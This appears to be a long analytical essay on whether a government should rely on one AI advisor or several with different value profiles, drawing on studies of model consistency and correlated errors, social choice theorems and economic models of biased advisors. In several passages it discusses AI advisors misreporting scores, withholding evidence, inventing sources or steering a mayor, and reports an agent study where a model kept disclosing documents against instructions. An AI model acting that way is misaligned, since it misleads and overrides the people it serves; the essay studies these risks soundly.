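Current models readily argue for a position when told to, as the Swedish and American studies of political bias showed. But arguing for one side is easier than giving a value a weight of 0.8. A good prosperity advisor should stop supporting the rail link if the economic case for it fails, and neither study tested anything like that.

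Models are much worse at noticing a conflict of values that nobody has pointed out. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which goals clashed, legitimate stakeholders disagreed or important information was missing, and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Some failed responses gave the mainstream view and left out the other stakeholders' positions. This was a small pilot with artificial prompts chosen to be hard, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, but they suggest that a government should tell its advisors explicitly which values to consider.

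An advisor's values may also change after installation. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between versions and languages. It reduced thousands of values to four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic notes that each version reflects a slightly different approach to training the model's character. An equality advisor could therefore give different advice after an update even if nobody had changed its profile, so its owners would need to repeat their tests after each one.

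### Do different models have different ideas?

A government that buys its advisors from different companies may get less variety than it hopes for. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Artificial Hivemind*, a study of more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. On average, answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same slogan word for word.

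In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the 80% similarity that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. When the researchers asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But the original study had no human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

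The models in these experiments were not told to differ, so the results are weak evidence of how advisors with opposed profiles would rank a given list of projects. They are more relevant to how the list is drawn up. If the city asked each advisor to propose projects for the site, all three might suggest a rail link, housing and a park, and miss a fourth project that residents would have preferred.

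### Correlated errors

The evidence that models share factual mistakes is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

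In the set of 71 models, coming from the same developer added only about two percentage points to how often two models agreed on wrong answers. Accuracy mattered more, as an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with a rise of more than five points. Picking the best model from each company, the obvious way to assemble a panel, may therefore produce heavily overlapping mistakes.

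Later studies put numbers on the overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. If N advisors are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

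N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Task | Models | Average error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Judging answers | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Rough estimates | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |

Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, so three forecasters would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones. Some of the models' apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, which would make every good model seem wrong on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the estimation questions as suspect, but removing those made little difference.

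*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests models on questions closer to those a government would ask. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but that answer lost the vote when too few models gave it.

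*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models in a test failed on 16 of 480 questions, and on 6 of 200 harder ones. These counts are small but far higher than the correlation between pairs of models predicts, and the excess remained when the researchers kept only one model per provider.

Studies differ on how much mixing suppliers helps. The study of small models found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Among the leading models that judged answers, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three judges from different families disagreed on about half the claims and made complementary errors, though the samples were small. The most promising figure is in *Agreement Overstates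 Evidence*, where the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of models with downloadable weights. The downloadable models were less accurate, so a government would have to give up some accuracy for more independence.

### Why a shared base model matters

Advisors with different values will often be one model with several profiles, because that is the cheapest way to build them. A profile changes how much weight the model gives each consideration, but the model's knowledge of traffic, house prices or wetlands comes from the same training under every profile.

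Suppose the base model learned an inflated traffic forecast, and the rail link's prosperity score should be 7 instead of 10. With the correct score, the prosperity advisor's total for the link would fall from 8.6 to 6.2, below the 6.6 it gives the housing, and it would recommend the housing. The other two advisors can't expose the mistake because they use the same forecast. The error also raises their totals for the rail link by 0.3 each, but this doesn't change their recommendations. The mayor hears three advisors argue about values, but none of them disputes the forecast, so the mayor may assume it is sound.

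In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) ran a similar test in which three agents built on GPT-5.5 judged whether a set of evidence supported a claim. Ji instructed one to be a sceptic, another to defend the claim and the third to check it as an expert in the subject, then had software rewrite these instructions to improve the results. One new version of the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy by five to six percentage points in two tests, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version. Ji concludes that different roles mostly change how readily the agents accept a claim and give them no new evidence.

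Identical copies also tend to be wrong on the same cases. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model were all wrong at once between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, depending on the version. Mixing models reduced the overlap, but some cases were difficult for all of them. Ji suggests using different models or different evidence. For example, the city could give the environment advisor a second traffic forecast from an independent source, which would probably help more than rewriting its profile.

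### Do models hold values coherently?

The discussion so far has assumed that a model has a stable set of priorities for a profile to change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested that assumption on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It examined only whether the models' choices followed a consistent pattern, not whether they were right.

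Each model acted as an agent in three situations where two courses of action were defensible. In one, a chemical leak was developing at an industrial site. The agent's instructions told it to wait for legal review, but an engineer asked it to intervene immediately. The others concerned selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and telling a customer about a financial firm's data policies. The researchers checked four conditions:

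- Rewording the situation should not change the choice.
- As the stakes rise, the choice may change, but it should not go back and forth.
- The model should not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- If everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model should take it.

They wrote five wordings of each situation at five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. Including extra runs for the fourth condition, each model made 10,500 choices. The overall score ranged from 0 to 1, and a model that completely failed any condition scored 0.

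No model met all four conditions in all three situations. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one situation. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one situation didn't predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policies.

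Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned with values at all. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three situations, and some of their own results are evidence against it. Four models scored at least 0.98 on the chemical leak. On the data policies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to withhold them in 85% to 90% of cases, and both scored about 0.8. Two models can evidently hold opposite positions fairly steadily, which is what plural advisors need to do. But this firmness was also a drawback, because Claude kept disclosing the details even after the firm's lawyers had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

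The agents had instructions from an employer but no detailed value profile, and such a profile might have made them steadier. Even so, the effect of rewording is a problem for anyone comparing advisors, because two profiles differ in wording as well as values, and two advisors may disagree only because of the wording. A sensible check is to write each profile in several ways and see whether the prosperity and equality advisors differ more from each other than each differs from its own reworded versions. If they don't, the mayor is not really hearing from two sets of values.

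Training values into a model doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An advisor that learned to protect wetlands in planning cases might not consider them when asked about farm subsidies.

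Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes two attempts to make such training carry over more widely. Model Spec Midtraining teaches a model what is in the document describing how it should behave, which improves what it learns from later alignment training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a quite different test fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. These experiments concerned misbehaviour, not the weighing of legitimate values, but a similar problem applies to an environment advisor trained on planning decisions. Testing it on more planning decisions would not show whether its values carry over to other kinds of decision. A budget or a road-building contract would be a better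 test.

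## What do the theorems on combining preferences say about the choice?

Suppose the city's three advisors keep to their value weightings and use the same scores for every project. Only one project fits on the site, so somebody still has to turn three rankings into one decision. The obvious method is to vote on the projects two at a time. The rail link beats the housing by two votes to one, because the prosperity and environment advisors both rank it higher. The housing beats the park because the prosperity and equality advisors prefer it. But the park beats the rail link because the equality and environment advisors prefer it, so every project loses to another.

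The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each individual's ranking is consistent. The order of the votes then decides the result. If the city first compares rail with housing and then puts the winner against the park, the park wins. If it starts with housing against the park, rail wins, and if it starts with the park against rail, housing wins.

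Averaging the advisors' scores avoids the cycle. The rail link gets (8.6 + 1.6 + 5.8) / 3 = 5.33, the housing 5.67 and the park 5.00. These are exactly the impartial advisor's totals, and this is no coincidence. If s is a project's list of scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the advisors' weights, then

(w₁·s + w₂·s + w₃·s) / 3 = ((w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3)·s

Each value's average weight is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or one third. So if the city only averages the scores, its three advisors give it the same result as a single advisor with those average weights. If it counts one advisor more than the others, a single advisor can still give the same result, but with different weights.

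Drawing lots among the advisors doesn't avoid this either, at least for decisions that recur many times. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a procedure that picks one person at random and applies the model that person would like best. If everyone's preferences are weights on the same list of features, as they assume, a single model can match the random mix's expected effect on each person's welfare, exactly or as closely as anyone likes.

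Separate advisors are therefore useful only if somebody looks at their individual scores as well as the average. The housing wins with an average of 5.67, but the environment advisor gives it 1.7. A mayor who sees only the average can't distinguish this from a case in which all three advisors gave it 5.67.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings could avoid problems like the voting cycle. He set five conditions:

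- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering:** it produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the result's order of A and B depends only on how the individuals order A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no individual whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

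Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when two or more individuals rank three or more options. Pairwise majority voting fails the ordering condition, as the city found. Always following the prosperity advisor meets every condition except the last.

The theorem can apply to a single impartial advisor as well as to a council, because its "individuals" don't have to be separate people or systems. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that they can be ethical principles or the factors in a planning decision. If the impartial advisor knew only how the city's projects rank on each value, it would have the same three rankings as the three advisors, and they would produce the same cycle. It avoids the cycle because it has numerical scores and somebody has told it how to weigh them, not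 because it is one system.

The theorem also applies to a system that learns from many people's rankings. The most common way to train chatbots on human preferences is to have people compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, includes a proof that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers as a Borda count would. A Borda count is the points system Sela used, where an option gets a point each time someone ranks it above another.

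The Borda count breaks the independence condition. In the city, the three projects tie at three points each. Suppose someone splits the park into two nearly identical designs, and all three advisors slightly prefer the first. That design gets six points, the housing five, the rail link four and the other park design three. The park now wins, although no advisor has changed their mind about parks, housing or trains. Splitting the housing or the rail link in the same way would have made that project win instead. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are especially common in chatbot training, because a model asked for several answers often gives the same one in different words. Giving duplicates less weight solves the problem, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

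A trained system can even break the weak Pareto principle, which a real Borda count never does. A reward model has to judge answers that nobody has rated, so it scores them by their features instead of one at a time. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple reward models of this kind can score B above A even when everyone ranks A above B. The features that separate A from B may matter little for the other comparisons, and fitting those comparisons can reverse the unanimous one. Later work extended the result to more complex models. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it gives separate advisors an advantage, because anyone can check three rankings for unanimity, while few people could find the same agreement inside a trained model.

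### Ways out of the theorem

One way out is to use scores that are comparable between individuals. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains, even with numerical scores, if nobody can say how one individual's points compare with another's. If the points are comparable, the city can add them up, or it can choose the project whose lowest score is highest, as the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice would suggest. Both methods pick the housing, though under the second the margin is small, with a lowest score of 1.7 for the housing and 1.6 for the rail link.

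The drawback is that somebody has to set the common scale. Suppose the prosperity advisor marked out of 20 instead of 10. Its scores would double, the averages would become 8.20 for the rail link, 7.87 for the housing and 5.50 for the park, and rail would win. The advisors' scores are comparable only because their designer made every set of weights add up to 1. This convention is reasonable, but it is also a decision about how much each advisor counts.

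Another way out is to restrict the preferences the method must handle. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting doesn't cycle. Amounts to spend on wetlands can be ordered this way, and the median advisor's favourite amount beats every other. The three projects for the site can't be, because each comes last in somebody's ranking, and the middle one of any three options on a line never comes last. A government that builds its own advisors could try to choose weightings that never produce a cycle, but it would have to know the options in advance and would leave out some of the disagreement it wanted to hear.

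Most real voting systems give up independence instead. The cost, besides the trouble with duplicates, is that many such systems exist and they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give this example with 23 voters and options A, B and C:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, which the ranked pairs method breaks by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. The rankings don't show which method is right, so whoever chooses the method may determine the winner.

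A council could also use a lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe "maximal lotteries", which assign each option a probability so that no other option or lottery would beat the chosen lottery on average in majority comparisons. If one option beats all the others, it is certain to be chosen. In the city's cycle, each project gets a probability of one third. This might suit a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, since its answers would reflect the disagreement. Most residents would probably not accept a lottery as a way to decide what to build.

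The last way around Arrow's theorem is to let one person decide. A mayor who reads three rankings and decides for herself is a dictator in Arrow's sense if her preference always prevails. This is less troubling than it sounds, because voters chose her and can remove her. The theorem is a problem for councils that must produce a joint answer by a fixed rule, and for single systems that must do so from many people's rankings, but not for several advisors who report to a human.

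### Advisors that misreport their scores

Averaging matches the impartial advisor only if the advisors report their scores honestly. An advisor built to promote prosperity might report 5.0 for the housing instead of its true score of 6.6. The housing's average would then fall from 5.67 to 5.13, and the rail link would win with 5.33.

A common remedy is to take the median score instead of the average. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 when two others give it 6. If that person reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what they want, but the median stays at 6. Conitzer and colleagues add that the median is safe only if people care only about bringing it closer to their own rating. The city's advisors, however, care about which project wins. With honest scores, the housing has the highest median, 6.6. If the prosperity advisor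 scores it at 0, its median drops to 1.7 and the rail link wins with 5.8.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that the problem affects every non-dictatorial voting rule that accepts all possible rankings, always picks one winner and can pick any of at least three options. Under any such rule, somebody will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Choosing an advisor at random and following it does reward honesty, as Wojtowicz and colleagues show for their models, but it brings back the lottery.

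This favours a single advisor, which has no rivals to outmanoeuvre, but not very strongly, because a government can inspect and retrain its advisors in a way it can't with voters. Applying each advisor's weights to a common set of scores in a spreadsheet would also prevent exaggeration.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging is one method among many, so a council might hope that a more sophisticated one would do something a single advisor can't. A theorem that the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 limits that hope. It concerns choices under risk, where an option may be a lottery over several outcomes. Suppose that each individual ranks such options by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities, and that the group does so too. Suppose also that whenever every individual is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent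 as well. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + constant

The group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, so the value it assigns to an option can depend only on the members' expected utilities. The members and the group all use expected utility, so each must value a coin toss between two options exactly halfway between them. A function that treats every such mixture this way is linear, so the group's value for an option is a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

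A council that is coherent in this sense and respects unanimity therefore acts like one advisor with some set of weights, however it debates or bargains. Suppose the council gives the prosperity advisor half the influence and the others a quarter each. It will make the same choices as a single advisor that puts a weight of 0.45 on prosperity and 0.275 on each of the other values. That advisor scores the rail link at 6.15, the housing at 5.90 and the park at 4.13, so the council chooses the rail link. The theorem doesn't determine how much influence each advisor should have, so somebody has to choose those weights, just as somebody has to choose the weights on the values for a single advisor.

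The main way to resist this conclusion is to deny that a group should maximise expected utility. In the earlier example, three projects scored 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on prosperity and the environment, and no weighted sum picked the compromise. If one advisor cares only about prosperity and the other only about the environment, both would rate a coin toss between the extreme projects at 5, so both would prefer it to the compromise. The council could toss the coin, but if it thinks the toss is better than choosing either extreme project outright, it isn't maximising expected utility. In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond defended this kind of preference, arguing that a toss gives both sides a fair chance.

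Many institutions act on the same idea when they allocate scarce places by lottery. But a single advisor could also recommend a coin toss, so the objection counts against weighted sums, not against having one advisor.

### When the advisors also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. If the advisors make different forecasts, their agreement can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

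It can happen to the city as well. Suppose the rail link will either attract new industry, which is worth +10 for prosperity and −10 for the environment, or replace car journeys, which is worth −10 for prosperity and +10 for the environment. The prosperity advisor is 90% sure it will attract industry, and the environment advisor is 90% sure it will replace car journeys. Each expects its own value to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, so both recommend the link. But no single forecast could justify both recommendations, because any gain for one value is an equal loss for the other. A council that automatically followed unanimous advice would build the link because its advisors disagreed about the facts.

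Averaging the advisors' totals also stops matching the impartial advisor's total when their forecasts differ. Suppose the prosperity advisor scores the rail link at 10 for prosperity and the other two score it at 7. The average of their totals is 5.13. A single advisor with equal weights and the average prosperity score of 8 would give the link 4.67. Averaging the totals puts most of the weight for prosperity on the prosperity advisor's own forecast, the one it has the most reason to inflate.

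In 2017, the American AI researcher Andrew Critch studied how one AI system should act for two parties with different values and beliefs if neither party could do better, as judged by its own values and beliefs, without the other doing worse. He showed that the system must change the parties' weights over time, multiplying each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what then happened. If two parties start with equal weights, and one gave a 90% chance to an event that the other thought 30% likely, their relative weights become 0.75 and 0.25 after the event happens. Both would accept this in advance because each expects its own predictions to prove right.

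For a government this is an odd way to settle questions of value. A good passenger forecast is a reason to trust the prosperity advisor's next forecast, but not to care less about wetlands. The agreement is also a bet between parties who can't both be right about the odds, so Mongin's doubts about unanimity apply to it. It is more sensible to settle the forecasts as well as possible and then apply the different values to them. That supports separating forecasting from applying values, which the city could do with one advisor or several.

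### The discursive dilemma

Voting on reasons can cause problems even when the advisors agree about what would justify a decision. Suppose they all accept that the city should build the rail link if and only if enough passengers will use it and the wetland will recover from the construction.

| Advisor | Enough passengers? | Will the wetland recover? | Build the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
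| Equality | Yes | No | No |
| Environment | No | Yes | No |

Each advisor's views are consistent, but a majority expects enough passengers, a majority expects the wetland to recover, and a majority opposes the link. A council that voted on all three questions would report that both conditions hold but recommend against building the link.

This problem, known as the discursive dilemma, is not limited to majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can accept any judgments that are consistent for each individual, treat all individuals equally, settle each question in the same way from the answers to that question alone, and always reach consistent conclusions. The council can vote on the two conditions and deduce that the city should build the link, or vote only on the conclusion and reject it. Voting on the conditions gives the public coherent reasons, and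 if the advisors' errors were independent, Condorcet's jury theorem would support relying on the majority's answer to each factual question, but this method overrules two of the three advisors on whether to build.

A single advisor with consistent beliefs avoids the dilemma, though a system that learned the most popular answer to each question separately could reproduce it. A mayor who receives three full reports is better off than one who relies on either of these. She can see that the two opponents of the link object for different reasons, and can pay for a passenger survey and a wetland study before deciding.

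### Is it impossible to align one system with everybody?

*Unified AI alignment is impossible*, a 2026 manuscript by Henselmans, Libert and two co-authors, argues that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders. It traces the paradoxes that rule out combining preferences fairly to Sen, who showed that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with respecting individual rights. According to the manuscript, these paradoxes can't arise when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it.

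A version of Sen's paradox can arise between two districts. The city can close a street to cars in the north, close one in the south, or close neither, and each district has the right to decide about its own street. The north likes car-free streets but thinks the south needs one more than it does, so it ranks south, north, neither. The south dislikes car-free streets but fears that a closure in the north would send it more traffic, so it ranks neither, south, north. The north uses its right to put closing its own street above closing neither, and the south uses its right to put closing neither above closing its own street. But both districts prefer closing the southern street to closing the northern one, so the city's ranking is again a cycle.

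The paradox comes from combining rights with unanimity, not from the number of AI systems, so a council that had to give one answer would face the same cycle. The argument therefore supports dropping the demand for a joint answer more than it supports replacing one advisor with a council. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that little is lost if each party runs its own AI system when one party's use has little effect on others. Otherwise, the paper favours principles that people could agree on despite their different values.

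Conitzer and colleagues are warier of having several systems. They compare it to a group that splits up because it can't agree on a restaurant, which is sometimes sensible but can divide people needlessly. A national government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with competing goals may come into conflict. They suggest avoiding such systems if possible, or designing them to make conflict less likely. The worry about conflict applies mainly to systems that act, since advisors that only write reports for the same mayor have fewer ways to harm one another.

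### Three reasons for the same weights

The theorems don't determine where the weights should come from. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a theory or set of principles, regardless of what the people affected think. A compromise solution combines their views by a fair procedure, such as a vote. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about what is right and acts on the resulting probabilities.

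In the city, the moral, compromise and epistemic solutions could all recommend the housing. Under the moral solution, a planner might hold that the three values matter equally. Under the compromise, a council might average its members' scores. Under the epistemic solution, a system might give each advisor's outlook a one-third chance of being correct and choose the project with the highest expected moral value. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the reasons for changing the weights differ. The moral solution would require a better moral argument, while a change in residents' opinions would be enough for the compromise. For the epistemic solution, those opinions would matter only as evidence of which outlook is correct.

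Robinson argues that the choice among the three approaches should depend on moral risk, and thinks that picking a moral theory is the riskiest, since the theory may be wrong and people may not accept it. Principles that everyone shares would be safer, but they often leave some of the disagreement unresolved. Compromise seems more acceptable, yet no method guarantees that everyone will accept the result. Compromise also gives people a reason to tamper with the inputs. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could bias an AI system by manipulating the values of the society it follows. The epistemic solution assumes that moral questions have true answers, which many people deny.

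The city can't avoid weights by discarding only the options that are worse on every value, because each of its projects is the best on one value. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system choosing among such options must use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human, and objects that asking a human every time doesn't scale. This is a serious problem for a system that moderates millions of posts, but a city with one building site can leave the decision to its mayor.

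## When do several biased advisors reveal more than one neutral advisor?

A mayor who makes the final choice still depends on what her advisors tell her. An advisor that wants a particular project built may leave out a survey or inflate a forecast. She could do no better than an advisor that knew every relevant fact, wanted exactly what she wanted and told her everything. Economists have studied what she can learn when no such advisor exists, or when she can't be sure she has found one.

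In these models, an advisor is biased if it prefers a different decision from the one the mayor would make if she knew all the facts. Weighting some values more heavily doesn't by itself make an AI system hide anything. The equality advisor could favour the housing and still report every score honestly. The models become relevant if training or instructions lead a system to promote its values by steering the mayor, or if the company that built it has a stake in the outcome.

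### Advisors who can withhold evidence but not lie

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisors who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose the prosperity advisor has one survey that predicts many rail passengers and another that predicts lasting damage to the wetland, and shows the mayor only the first. If she knows that the wetland survey exists and that the advisor wants the rail link, she can guess why the advisor withheld that survey.

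This kind of suspicion can make even a single biased advisor reveal all the evidence. An advisor with an excellent wetland result will show it. One with a fairly good result must then show it too, or the mayor will assume it is mediocre or worse. The same reasoning applies to each weaker result, down to the worst.

A mayor who has never heard of the wetland survey can't reason this way, but the environment advisor would show it to her. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests among advisors can make up for a decision-maker's lack of knowledge and suspicion. This requires that, for every wrong decision, at least one advisor prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it. The city's advisors have the necessary interests over its three projects, because each project is some advisor's favourite. But they might all keep quiet about a fourth project that the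 mayor would have liked best.

The assumption that advisors can't lie is hard to meet with language models, because they can invent sources. A city could come closer to meeting it by accepting only claims that an official can check against a document.

### Advisors who can say anything

Economists call advice "cheap talk" when the advisor can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that under these conditions a single biased advisor can convey only rough information, and less of it as the bias grows.

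Suppose the right amount to spend on restoring a wetland is equally likely to be anything from nothing to €100 million. The environment advisor knows the amount but always wants to spend €10 million more. If the mayor believed its exact figures, it would overstate each one by €10 million, and if she subtracted €10 million to correct for this, it would overstate them by €20 million. It can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is above or below €30 million, and she then spends the middle of that range, either €65 million or €15 million. When the right amount is exactly €30 million, the advisor wants €40 million, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie whether the right amount is higher or lower. An advisor that wanted at least €25 million too much could tell her nothing useful.

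In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) added a second expert, who hears the first one's advice before speaking. If both experts want to spend too much, the mayor gains nothing by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. If one wants to spend too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps. A single exchange still can't reveal the exact amount, but a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may. This is partly because people have reason to believe an admission that goes against the speaker's interest. If a treasury advisor that always wants to spend less accepts the environment advisor's figure of €60 million, the mayor can take that figure more seriously.

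How much the advisors reveal therefore depends on which way they lean on the question at hand, and different values don't guarantee opposite leanings. An equality advisor and an environment advisor may both want a larger city budget, in which case the mayor would have two advisors with the same bias on that question.

### Advice on two questions at once

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has at least two dimensions, two biased experts together can usually reveal everything they know, even if their biases are large. For this to work, the mayor has to choose her questions so that neither expert can gain by distorting its answer.

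Suppose the right plan is to spend €60 million on housing and €40 million on wetlands. Advisor A wants €10 million more for each. Advisor B wants €10 million more for housing and €10 million less for wetlands. The mayor asks B for the total, because B's two biases cancel out in the total, and asks A for the difference between the two amounts, because A wants to raise both equally. B answers €100 million and A answers €20 million, so she can work out the plan.

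Neither advisor gains by lying. A would like to spend €70 million and €50 million, but B's answer fixes the total at €100 million. A's honest answer divides that total in the way closest to what A wants. Likewise, once A's answer fixes the difference between the two amounts, B's honest answer gives the result closest to what B wants.

The method fails if the two advisors' biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite ones. If A wants €10 million more for both and B wants €20 million more for both, neither will be honest about the total. But two advisors who both want more of everything can still reveal the right plan if they want the extra money in different proportions, although the mayor would have to ask less obvious questions. The method also fails if the council has already set the total, since only one question remains. The mayor must also know each advisor's bias, which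 is an argument for publishing the value weightings of AI advisors.

In all these examples, the advisors know the right amounts exactly. Real forecasts contain errors, so two honest advisors will sometimes contradict each other, and the mayor can't treat a contradiction as proof that somebody lied.

### Why two advocates may search harder

Advisors also have to find evidence before they can reveal it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that an employer may get evidence more cheaply from two partisans than from one neutral investigator. Their model assumes that the employer can base pay on the final decision but not on the investigators' effort or the evidence they find.

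Suppose a city can widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. Looking for evidence in favour of widening costs an investigator €1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, and the same goes for closure. If the city gets evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it gets evidence for both or neither, it leaves the road alone.

The city could promise a neutral investigator a bonus whenever the road changes. Searching on one side produces a change 40% of the time. Searching on both sides raises this only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because evidence for one change often cancels out evidence for the other. The second search costs €1,000 and adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least €1,000 / 0.08 = €12,500. On average, the city pays 0.48 × €12,500 = €6,000 for €2,000 of work.

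If the city hires one advocate for widening and one for closure, each wins 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of €1,000 / 0.24, or about €4,167, is enough to make each advocate search, and the bonuses cost the city €2,000 in total on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

Developers don't pay AI systems wages, but they do train them with rewards. A system rewarded whenever an official acted on its advice might learn to stop looking once it had found a persuasive argument. The obvious remedy is to reward the evidence directly, which the employer in Dewatripont and Tirole's model can't do. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows contracts that depend on the information provided, and still concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.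 But that result concerns agents who must be paid to make an effort. A government that can instruct one system to spend equal computing time on each side has less need of advocates.

### Competition among misaligned AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply similar reasoning to a user who consults several AI advisors, none of which is perfectly aligned with her. They prove that she can do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned advisor if some weighted mix of the advisors' aims is close to hers.

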